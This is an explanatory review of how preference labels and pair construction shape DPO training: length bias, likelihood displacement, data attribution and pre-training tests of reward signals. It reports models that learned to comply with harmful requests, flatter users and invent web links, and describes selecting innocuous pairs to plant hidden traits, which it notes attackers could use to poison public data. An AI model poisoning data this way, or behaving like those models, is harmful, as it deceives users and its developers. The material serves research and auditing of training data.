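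Random errors also did considerable damage in this task. A noisy verifier that preferred the worse text in 14% of comparisons lowered the score to 0.68 and 0.65. After adjusting for the training steps that had any effect, Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that over-generous verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage per ranking error as over-strict ones, a group that includes the noisy verifiers. Over-generous verifiers also did more damage per error when they repeated the experiment with other software and models, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The sufficiency check did much less damage in these repeats, between 0.02 and 0.10 instead of about 0.22.

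## What else does the model learn from the pairs?

Even if every label is correct, the policy can learn something from the pairs that nobody intended. Suppose the better response in most pairs also has more headings. The policy then learns to use more headings as well as to write better answers, because DPO has no information about why one response was preferred. Training pushes the policy towards any feature that is more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones.

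### The average difference

A simple kind of model, the log-linear policy, makes this exact. It describes each response y to a prompt x by a list of numbers f(x, y), such as its length, its number of headings and whether it is correct. Each number has a weight in θ, and the response's probability grows exponentially with the weighted sum:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta \cdot f(x,y')}}$$

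The gradient of a response's log-probability is f(x, y) minus the average of f over everything the policy might write for that prompt. The chosen response c and the rejected response r have the same prompt, so this average cancels when DPO subtracts one gradient from the other. Since the weight σ(−h) starts at one half for every pair, one step on all N pairs with learning rate η changes θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x_i, c_i) - f(x_i, r_i)\big]$$

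So the first step is proportional to the average feature difference and doesn't depend on the reason for the label. If 70% of chosen responses and 50% of rejected ones are correct, the average difference in correctness is 0.2. If 60% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones have headings, the average difference in headings is 0.4. The first step then raises the weight on headings twice as much as the weight on correctness.

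If headings tend to accompany correct answers but don't always, long training can teach the model to rely less on headings and more on correctness, because the pairs that headings already rank correctly have less and less influence on its updates. A short run may end before that happens.

The same formula describes a neural network's first training step if we replace f with the gradient of each response's log-probability. Real language models may also be closer to log-linear than one would expect. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT lecture, describes evidence that a model's log-probability for a response is roughly the inner product of two vectors, each with about 10,000 numbers. One vector represents the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), and the other the user's prompt and the response.

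A feature can be a strong clue to the label even if it has nothing to do with quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* works out how strong for datasets in which one fixed model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Suppose the first model uses some feature with probability p_c and the second with probability p_r. Someone who sees only this feature, and flips a coin when both responses have it or neither does, can guess the label with accuracy

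$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the models use headings in 80% and 30% of their responses, the accuracy is 75%. Collecting more pairs doesn't lower it, because the two models still use headings at the same rates. If the first model uses more headings in mathematics and the second uses more in conversation, the differences may cancel in an overall average, but the policy can still distinguish mathematics from conversation and learn to use headings differently in each.

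In the paper's experiments, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model averaged 38.8% on four benchmarks before preference training. Training on its original preference data, which has responses from many models and labels from a judge, raised the average by 4.8 points. Training on data from pairs of fixed models lowered it by 0.1 points on average, although the policy separated these chosen and rejected responses more easily during training. Using more models to write the responses partly fixed the problem for most of the policies tested, even without a judge. But adding models can't remove a habit that is correlated with quality across all of them, for example if stronger models generally write longer answers.

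### Length

The two responses in almost every pair differ in length, so length is one of the easiest features to teach by accident. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, tried to make a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model write Chinese that sounded less like a machine. The model wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts that asked for about 300 characters. A judge compared the responses in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and Qian kept the pairs where the two verdicts agreed. The chosen response was shorter in 68% of those pairs.

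| Training | Pairs | Median length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 237 |
| DPO | 89 | 151 |
| DPO, lengths within 30 characters of each other | 90 | 121 |
| DPO | 240 | 75 |
| DPO with likelihood term, weight 0.1 | 240 | 156 |
| DPO with likelihood term, weight 0.3 | 240 | 173 |

With 240 pairs, the median response length fell by 162 characters, even though the two responses in a pair never differed by more than 100. DPO trained the model to favor shorter responses, not to match the length of the chosen ones. Similarly, Geng and colleagues' model, trained to prefer three headings over two, produced text that was nearly all headings.

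Pairing responses of similar length did not prevent the shortening. Even when the two responses differed in length by no more than 30 characters, the judge picked the shorter one 62% of the time. Qian attributes the shortening to the judge's preference for a colloquial style, since colloquial Chinese tends to be brief.

Qian tried to restore the lost length with the likelihood term that Pang and colleagues had added to DPO for mathematics. The term recovered a little over half of it, but the higher weight also removed the improvement in style, so Qian preferred a weight of 0.1.

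This is a very small study, with one judge, one kind of essay and 240 training pairs from 24 prompts. The runs also differed in their number of training steps, so the drop from 151 to 75 characters may not be due to the extra pairs alone. Some of the shortening may have been an improvement, because the model repeated itself less after training. The judge that compared the trained models with the original had also supplied the training labels, and it favored short answers. It preferred the first DPO model to the original in 83% of 24 comparisons, counting ties as half, and the model with the lower likelihood weight in 77%.

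In most preference training, responses get longer instead. *ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes longer responses without a matching gain in quality as a common result of DPO, and cites evidence that the cause is a bias towards long responses in the data. Feuer and colleagues give an example from 2024, when a judge-based benchmark ranked an 8-billion-parameter model above GPT-4. The smaller model answered every prompt in a verbose, didactic and blandly polite way. Whether responses get longer or shorter therefore depends on the labels, and a developer can estimate the direction before training by comparing the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses.

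The DPO loss adds a complication of its own, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The chosen response gains 4 and the rejected one gains 2, so with β = 0.1 the implicit reward gap h rises by 0.2, although the policy treats the tokens of both responses the same. A common variant of DPO, which *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* used in its experiments, divides each change by the length of the response:

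$$h_{\text{norm}} = \beta\left[\frac{\ell_c - \ell_c^{\text{ref}}}{|y_c|} - \frac{\ell_r - \ell_r^{\text{ref}}}{|y_r|}\right]$$

In the example, this gap stays at 0. The division removes the advantage of adding up more tokens, but if the chosen responses are longer on average, the policy can still learn to write longer ones.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO can widen the gap between the two responses while making both less probable. Likelihood displacement is the fall in the chosen response's probability. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse than either response in the pair. In an example from Chen and colleagues, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it much more likely to answer "Yes".

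The log-linear policy shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for help with something harmful, and the policy can give only three answers. Its only feature is how firmly an answer refuses, with "Yes" scoring 0, "No" 1 and "Never" 2. If "No" is chosen over "Never", the chosen response refuses less firmly, so training lowers the weight θ on firmness.

| Weight θ | Yes | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) |
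|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| −1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| −2 | 87% | 12% | 2% |

"No" becomes far more likely than "Never", as the label demands. But "Yes" is even less firm than "No", so it gains the most. More generally, a small DPO step on one pair changes the log-probability of any response y in proportion to

$$\big(f(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]\big) \cdot \big(f(x,c) - f(x,r)\big)$$

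where the expectation is the policy's current average. The responses that gain most are the ones that lie farthest in the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one. They need not be in the data.

Both answers in this pair are refusals, so the refusal cancels out and only the difference in firmness remains. This fits the explanation Chen and colleagues take from earlier work, which links displacement to pairs of very similar responses.

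In an experiment that Razin and colleagues published in 2024, Gemma-2B-it, a small model from Google, initially refused to outline how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. The researchers paired the model's refusals with each other and used DPO to train it to prefer one refusal in each pair. Afterwards the model complied with unsafe prompts. The chosen responses were good and the labels may well have been right, but the pairs contained no example of complying, so nothing in them lowered the probability of complying.

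*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a related effect. As the chosen and rejected responses both become less probable, probability can shift to outputs the model was already confident about, while unlikely text becomes disproportionately rarer. Such a model would probably write less varied responses, but this is an inference from the probabilities. A direct test would compare many samples for the same prompt before and after training.

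Displacement isn't always harmful. A long response is one of many possible texts, so it matters little if its exact wording becomes less likely, provided the probability goes to other good answers. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tries to explain why DPO so often improves a model's output despite displacement. The danger is greatest when a small shift in the wrong direction changes what the response does, such as whether it refuses a request or complies.

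Training statistics can't show whether a model is safe. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a 1-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model, describes three failed attempts to teach refusals with DPO. In one of them, the model had written the pairs itself and the training margin and accuracy were nearly perfect, yet it refused none of the 16 harmful requests in a test. The report attributes the failure to a small dataset and the model's strong initial tendency to comply. It doesn't establish that displacement was involved, but the loss and margin would look just as good if it were.

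### Remedies for displacement

The likelihood term is the simplest remedy because it directly penalises a fall in the probability of the chosen response. Razin and colleagues instead removed the pairs whose responses were most similar in the model's internal vectors. According to Chen and colleagues, removing these pairs reduced displacement more than the likelihood term did.

Removing similar pairs also removes information, so ComPO, the method of Chen and colleagues, keeps them. It trains with ordinary DPO on pairs whose responses have clearly different probabilities. For the rest, it tries many small random changes to some of the model's parameters and checks whether each change makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. It uses these yes-or-no results to estimate a direction that does both, and moves the parameters that way.

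Chen and colleagues report improvements for versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. These benchmarks measure general chat quality, so the gains don't show that the method would have preserved the refusals in the 2024 experiment. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) continues the idea of learning from comparisons between slightly different versions of a model.

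Other recent methods also keep the difficult pairs or change the loss:

- *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) introduces MixDPO, which takes the difficulty of the pairs into account during training instead of dropping the hard ones. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, it beat both DPO with a likelihood term and DPOP, an earlier loss designed to prevent displacement.
- *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* adds a term that keeps the total probability of the two responses constant. If the chosen response starts at 2% and the rejected one at 3%, and the rejected one falls to 1%, the term favours a rise to 4% for the chosen one.
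- *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence from which DPO is derived with other measures of how far the policy has moved.

These remedies haven't all been compared on the same data, so it is hard to say which works best. Whichever one a developer uses, it makes sense to track the chosen responses' log-probabilities during training and to read what the model writes for sensitive prompts.

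### Hidden features in preference data

Developers know to compare the average lengths of responses, but other features are harder to anticipate. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds these features without a predefined list. The tool computes an embedding of each response in a pair and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a vector down into a few recurring parts, then describes each difference with about four out of 32 features. A language model names each feature from examples, and a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

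They applied the tool to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the features it found:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 points |
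| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 points |

Chatbot Arena users voted against refusals, often in favour of toxic content, while Anthropic's annotators preferred responses that refused unethical requests. A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore trains on contradictory labels. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful Arena examples, the safety score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

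The features captured 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting the labels, so they don't explain everything. The regression also doesn't prove that a feature caused people's choices. That matters less for predicting what a model will learn, because a model trained with DPO can learn a feature that merely correlates with the real reason for a choice.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* uses features inside a language model to predict what DPO will teach it. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for interpreting models, ran preference pairs through a model before training and looked at which internal features they would promote. Its predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what the model actually learned (R² = 0.9). Most of the case studies used Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs behind the Olmo models, and they turned up several unwanted lessons:

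- The model gave many more links in answers about sensitive topics, and nearly all of the web addresses were invented.
- It praised users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics. Before DPO, it had answered them neutrally.
- It complied with more harmful requests, especially ones framed as fiction.
- It became enthusiastic about a peculiar kind of fan fiction, in which characters pass gas in a pond and the smell kills the fish. The chosen responses in these pairs wrote the scene and the rejected ones politely declined.

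Goodfire expected DPO to make the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter or agree with users, but general tests showed almost no change. The increase was limited to a narrow kind of question, so it barely showed in an average over many topics. Fixing problems was harder than finding them, and Goodfire could only partly reduce the invented links and the flattery. To check its method, the company added mentions of goblins to the data until about half of the trained model's responses brought them up. Goodfire then used its method to find and remove the cause. These results come from a post that promotes Goodfire's product, but academic work on the same family of models supports some of them.

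Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct gave more weight to safety-related values after supervised fine-tuning and less after DPO. They could predict how DPO would change the model's values from the dataset alone. To do this, they took the difference in the model's internal activations between each chosen and rejected response and measured how closely it aligned with a direction for each value. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes.

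The longer account, *Where do LLM values come from*, is more cautious and calls the overall results somewhat inconclusive. Many of the values rise and fall with the model's general tendency to refuse, so the method may mostly predict that one tendency. But several findings fit the average-difference argument. A random 1% of a dataset gave almost the same predictions as the whole. Training only on the half of a dataset that agreed with its average direction strengthened the change in values. Training on the opposing half gave weaker and less predictable changes, so the average doesn't fully explain what the model learns.

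### Tracing a behaviour back to its pairs

When a trained model misbehaves, developers may want to know which pairs caused it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied OLMo 2 7B, which learned during DPO to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. For example, the model complied when asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words, but still refused when the request had no word limit.

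The method represents both the behaviour and the training pairs as differences between activations. The researchers took 150 such requests, which the model refused before DPO and answered harmfully afterwards. They subtracted the refusal's activations from the harmful answer's and averaged the differences. They then computed the chosen-minus-rejected difference for each of the 378,000 training pairs and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to that average. The highest-ranked pairs contained harmful requests, often with detailed formatting instructions, where the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused.

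The team repeated the DPO training with changed data. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced them by 78%, with a small loss on grade-school mathematics. Twenty models had written the dataset's responses, and dropping the four most problematic models reduced harmful responses by 84%. Ranking the pairs cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients and $500 for a language model as judge. However, both alternatives worked better when the team removed the fewest pairs.

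The pairs at the bottom of the ranking had the opposite effect, training the model to refuse, because their chosen responses refused and their rejected ones complied. *Where do LLM values come from* points out that a ranking like this always has a top and a bottom, so it can't explain why one group of pairs influenced the model more than the other. Which group has more influence depends on the balance across the dataset and on how the model generalises from it.

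It's also unclear how often such audits will work. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested similar methods on supervised fine-tuning data, and for most behaviours none of them beat removing examples at random. In one case, fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling", but removing the 10% that the methods selected did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" less often. Preference pairs may be easier to audit, since subtracting the rejected response from the chosen one removes much of what they share. The compliance that Goodfire traced may also have been unusually easy to trace, because thousands of pairs explicitly rewarded it.

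### Ordinary pairs that teach an unrelated trait

Preference data can sometimes teach a model a trait that isn't visible in any individual pair. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), the research behind the MIT lecture, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues selected subsets of ordinary preference data that gave a model a trait with no apparent connection to the text. One subset contained only English, yet the model trained on it answered in Spanish. Models trained on other subsets favored a particular animal or took on the persona of an evil ruler.

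The selection starts with a system prompt s that describes the trait, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish. For each pair, a model computes how much this prompt strengthens its preference for the chosen response:

$$\Delta = \big[\log \pi(c \mid x, s) - \log \pi(r \mid x, s)\big] - \big[\log \pi(c \mid x) - \log \pi(r \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of −210 without the system prompt and −205 with it, and the rejected response goes from −200 to −201. The difference between them goes from −10 to −4, so Δ is 6. The researchers removed pairs directly related to the trait, kept those with the highest scores from the rest, and trained another model on them without the system prompt.

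This score is the implicit reward gap h, without the factor β, for a model that already has the trait. The reference is the same model without the trait. Acquiring the trait would therefore help the policy rank the selected pairs correctly.

Weak connections to a trait can add up across many pairs. If each pair's difference vector had length 1 and pointed in a random direction in a 10,000-dimensional space, its cosine with the trait's direction would typically be about 0.01, positive or negative. Among the 5% of pairs with the highest cosines, the average would be about 0.02, which would be impossible to notice by reading a pair. But across 10,000 of these high-cosine pairs, the components along the trait would sum to about 206, while the other components would mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 100. The total would have a cosine of 0.9 with the trait. Real pairs are not random vectors,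 since many share directions such as helpfulness, so the effect should be less clean in practice.

The trait can also pass to a model other than the one used to select the pairs. Syla and Li attribute this to similarities in how models represent text. An attacker might therefore use the method to tamper with public preference data without access to the model later trained on it. In these experiments, the researchers chose pairs deliberately to produce the trait, and it isn't known how often ordinary filtering does something similar by accident.

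*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed that DPO on pairs selected this way strengthens the intended trait more than DPO on a random subset. It also introduced SALVE, a method for finding a system prompt that would account for the data as a whole. On the selected pairs, SALVE recovered prompts that reflected the hidden trait, so auditors could use it to look for an effect they couldn't see in any single pair.

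## How can signals be combined, and tested before training?

Developers often score the same responses with several signals because different signals make different mistakes. Exact match can't distinguish a clear solution from a muddled one with the same answer, and a reward model may score a fluent wrong answer above a clumsy right one. Developers can apply one signal only to responses that pass another, add the scores together, or keep only the pairs that the signals rank the same way.

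### Correctness first, then quality

A gate ranks every response that passes a check above every response that fails it, and a second signal ranks the responses within each group. If the check is for correctness, the chosen response in a preference pair would be the correct response with the highest second score, and the rejected response would be an incorrect one. This assumes that the check is reliable and that polish can't make up for a wrong answer. If a correct response fails the check by mistake, it can't become the chosen response, however high its second score.

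In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) built HERO, a method of this kind for GRPO. They first compared signals on 750 responses to mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check by rule. The best rule-based verifier accepted no wrong answers but only 68% of the right ones. A reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 92% of the right answers at a low cutoff but also 46% of the wrong ones, so they used the verifier as the gate.

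HERO rescales the reward model's score s separately for the responses that the verifier rejected and those it accepted:

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}} & \text{if rejected} \\[2ex] 1 - \beta + 2\beta\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}} & \text{if accepted} \end{cases}$$

The minimum and maximum are taken from the response's own group, accepted or rejected. Suppose α and β are both 0.05, two accepted responses have scores of 8 and 3, and two rejected ones have scores of 9 and 1. The accepted responses get rewards of 1.05 and 0.95, and the rejected ones get 0.05 and −0.05. The rejected response with a score of 9 therefore gets a much lower reward than either accepted response, even though the reward model scored it highest. HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

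The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems that were easy to verify, 2,000 that were hard to verify, or an equal mixture of the two. The table shows average accuracy on four easy-to-verify and two hard-to-verify test sets. After a short round of fine-tuning but before this training, the model averaged 48.2% on the easy-to-verify sets and 47.1% on the hard-to-verify sets.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model alone | Verifier alone | HERO |
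|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to verify | Hard | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to verify | Easy | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to verify | Hard | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Mixture | Easy | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Mixture | Hard | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

HERO beat the better single signal by 1.7 to 9.2 points here, and by 2.0 to 5.6 points with a second, weaker model. The reward model's results on all four easy test sets need some caution because they are identical for the hard and mixed training problems, which looks like a copying error. A reward model with 72 billion parameters worked no better in HERO than the one with 7 billion.

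Grading the wrong answers helped more than grading the right ones, perhaps because it lets the policy learn from prompts on which every response fails. But the gate has no effect on those prompts. GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would scale the small score differences up to full-size advantages, so the reward model alone would determine the update. Training on hard-to-verify problems with only the reward model raised the average score it gave from below 5 to above 40, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% to nearly zero.

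A developer building preference pairs has to decide whether to pair two wrong answers by their reward model scores or drop the prompt. Tao and colleagues didn't test preference pairs, but that collapse is a good reason to drop the prompt.

### Adding the scores

In a weighted sum, a large enough lead on one signal can outweigh a deficit on another. The scores need a common scale first, or the signal with the widest spread determines the preference in nearly every pair. Chang and colleagues took BLEU and reward model scores, subtracted each signal's mean and divided by its standard deviation, then averaged the results. The average agreed with Chatbot Arena users more often than either signal did alone.

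Averaging signals helps because unrelated errors partly cancel. Suppose two signals measure the same quality, and each has an error variance equal to the variance in quality. Half of the margin between two responses on either signal then reflects a real difference in quality. If the signals are averaged, that share rises to two thirds when their errors are independent, but only to 57% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

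Correctness and polish are different qualities, so adding their scores works less well. Tao and colleagues tried weighted sums of the verifier's verdict and the reward model's score, giving the verdict a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Accuracy on the easy test sets was between 55.9% and 58.7%, about the same as with the verifier alone. On one of the hard sets, the sums reached at most 61.4%, compared with 61.0% for the verifier alone and 73.2% for HERO.

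The weights may matter less than the list of things to add. When AVPO's developers adjusted the weights in their mixed score, the pairs hardly changed. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, show how much damage a badly chosen component can do. They adapted two Qwen3 models to Cantonese, but fine-tuning harmed the models' reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter model left its reasoning section empty in 64.5% of responses. The team used DPO to repair this. Each model wrote four responses to each of 60,850 prompts, and the team ranked them by a composite score:

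| Component | Source | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | 3.0 |
| Completeness of the final answer | Same judge | 3.0 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | Same judge | 2.0 |
| Reasoning is in Cantonese | Classifier | 2.0 |
| Length of the final answer | Logarithm of character count | 1.5 |
| Length of the reasoning | Logarithm of character count | 0.8 |

A response also couldn't be chosen if its reasoning was in another language, or if it both lacked reasoning and had a low overall score. The chosen response had to have a longer final answer than the rejected one, and their composite scores had to differ by at least 1.0. These rules left 12,204 pairs for the smaller model and 14,679 for the larger, 30-billion-parameter model.

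DPO restored the reasoning. The smaller model's benchmark average rose from 49.0 to 59.2, recovering about half of what it had lost in fine-tuning. But the models largely stopped following the benchmark's instruction to answer with a single letter. The share of bare-letter answers fell from 99% before fine-tuning to 70% after it, and then to 10% after DPO. On questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's score fell from 89% to 77% because 29 of its 84 responses didn't begin with a letter.

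Cheng and colleagues blame the pairs, which rewarded length but not following instructions. The composite favoured length more than its weights suggest, because the judge's scores ran only from 0 to 1 before weighting. With natural logarithms and no further rescaling, doubling the length of the final answer adds 1.5 × 0.69, or 1.04 points, which is enough by itself to pass the minimum gap.

In a later stage of reinforcement learning, the team multiplied the signals instead of adding them. A response in the wrong format scored zero, and one in the wrong language lost part or all of its reward, so a good answer couldn't make up for either error.

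### Keeping the labels that signals agree on

If two signals pick the right winner with probabilities a₁ and a₂ and their errors are independent, the chance that a shared verdict is right is

$$\frac{a_1 a_2}{a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)}$$

If two signals are each right on 75% of pairs and their errors are independent, they agree on 62.5% of pairs, and 90% of those agreed labels are right. If they share errors and agree on 80% of pairs instead, only 81% of the agreed labels are right. Close agreement can therefore mean that two signals share errors, so it makes sense to combine signals of different kinds, such as a reward model and overlap with a reference answer.

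Requiring agreement also reduces the amount of data. In *FinRegQA-EU*, requiring three judges to be unanimous removed 60% of the questions. The remaining pairs tend to have obvious differences, so a model trained on them may learn little about close calls. Requiring agreement also doesn't remove a bias that every verdict shares. Qian dropped 75 of 382 pairs because the verdicts in the two orders disagreed, but the judge's preference for short responses remained.

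### What benchmark scores predict

A developer could choose a reward model from the top of a leaderboard, which ranks models by how often they pick the better response. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must find the one good response among four. The researchers also had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses by Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prompts from seven other tests. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of this selection.

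The benchmark scores predicted training results much less well. The team trained the same policy with 17 reward models, using PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that DPO had reached from similar data. The exceptions were reward models built on a different base model from the policy's, or trained on different prompts. These produced much worse policies, even though some were among the benchmark's top scorers. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a top reward model's recipe rather than download the model.

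*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the best reward models, a higher score on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. This evidence is more directly relevant to preference pairs because, according to Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *R-Align*, the training used DPO.

Lai and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. When the judges were used as rewards in reinforcement learning, Qwen3-14B kept improving an 8-billion-parameter policy, while RRM-32B made it collapse. Their explanations differed more than their accuracy. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with the wrong reason, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In an example from the paper, a judge correctly prefers the kinder reply to someone upset about a failed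 presentation, but prefers it for its bullet points. A judge that reasons this way would choose wrongly in another pair if the unkind reply had the bullet points.

Across the judges tested, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policies' results. The correlation was 0.92 to 0.96 when a verdict counted as correct only if the judge's reason was also right. That is impressive, but it comes from only a handful of judges, several of which the team had trained to give better reasons. Another limitation is that Gemini 3 Pro both supplied most of the reference reasons and decided which of the judges' reasons matched them.

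*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. It reports rank correlations of 0.37 with PPO results and 0.26 with best-of-N selection, the highest of the three benchmarks it compared. These figures are consistent with rankings of only six models, too few to show that any of the correlations differs from zero.

Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between a reference model's agreement with users and the results of training on its references. They compared only five reference models, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.94, and we can't tell from this result whether agreement predicts training results.

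### Trials with known answers

A developer can learn more by testing the signal on the task itself, starting with cases where the right verdict is certain. If the signal uses reference answers, the developer can change a date or insert a "not" in a correct response and count how often the original scores higher. The developer should also reword the correct version because, as in the treaty example, overlap and embeddings fail mainly when the wording differs too. Malik and colleagues also included questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model's scores should differ more between right and wrong answers than among right answers.

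*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) recommends measuring a verifier's false positives and false negatives together with its coverage, the share of responses it can parse. In Ray's test, Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that broke a strict rule for stating the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of them, but its coverage was 76%, compared with 90% for Math-Verify. A third program, which checks structured data, accepted none of 80 faulty responses, but its coverage was zero, so this result does not show that it can detect faults.

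A judge can pass such trials and still be biased. Qian's judge got 16 out of 16 known-answer pairs right, but training on its labels still made the policy write far too little. Sixteen successes are also compatible with a true accuracy of about 80%.

### Human choices on the policy's own responses

People should then compare pairs of responses written by the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' responses but low accuracy on the policy's own worked poorly for reinforcement learning. Similarly, ROUGE's agreement with people fell to chance on summaries by a better model.

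How many comparisons this takes depends on how often the signal really agrees with people. If that rate is p, the number needed to tell it from chance is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.842 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| True rate of agreement | Comparisons needed |
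|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

Ties don't count towards these numbers, so if people call a fifth of the pairs ties, you need about 243 comparisons instead of 194. The comparisons should also come from different prompts, because several pairs from one prompt carry less information than the same number from separate prompts. Qian gives rules of thumb with larger samples, such as 300 comparisons for a rate of 60%.

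Choosing between two decent signals takes more work than showing that one of them beats chance. Suppose they pick different winners in 30% of pairs, and one is 5 percentage points more accurate overall. That signal is then right in 58% of the disputed pairs, and showing that it is better takes about 280 disputed pairs, or more than 900 pairs in all. People need to label only the disputed pairs.

### Inspecting the pairs and trying them out

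Once the signal has labelled some pairs, a program can compare the chosen and rejected responses for length, headings, lists, refusals and other features that are easy to count. This check takes minutes and would have caught the length problems in both Qian's pairs and the Cantonese pairs. For the larger Cantonese model, the chosen answers averaged 1,861 tokens and the rejected ones 880. A difference isn't always a fault, since a better answer may need more words. But if the signal matches human judgments much less often when the longer response is the worse one, it's probably rewarding length.

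Best-of-N selection can preview what a signal favours before training. The policy writes, say, 16 responses to each prompt, and an evaluator of a different kind compares the signal's highest-scoring response with a random one. People are the safest evaluators, because related metrics share errors. For preference pairs, the evaluator should also see the signal's lowest-scoring responses, since the policy will learn from the contrast between the highest and lowest. If the highest-scoring responses get worse as N grows, the signal is giving its top scores to responses it has misjudged. Selection can only find text that the policy already writes, but training can push well beyond that, which may be why good results in selection don't guarantee good results in training.

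The last test is a small training run, with the conditions for success written down beforehand. Qian's first run used 89 pairs and took four and a half minutes on a GPU. Of the project's five runs, three broke Qian's preset limits on length or style, so the blind comparison covered only the other two. A small run can also understate a problem. The worst shortening appeared only in a longer run with more pairs, so even tolerable drift in a small run deserves attention.

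The developer should judge the pilot by what the model writes. The smaller Cantonese model ranked 98.5% of held-out pairs correctly after 100 steps, and Cheng and colleagues note that both of their DPO runs would have looked successful from the training curves. A few dozen prompts asking for a one-letter answer would have revealed the problem.
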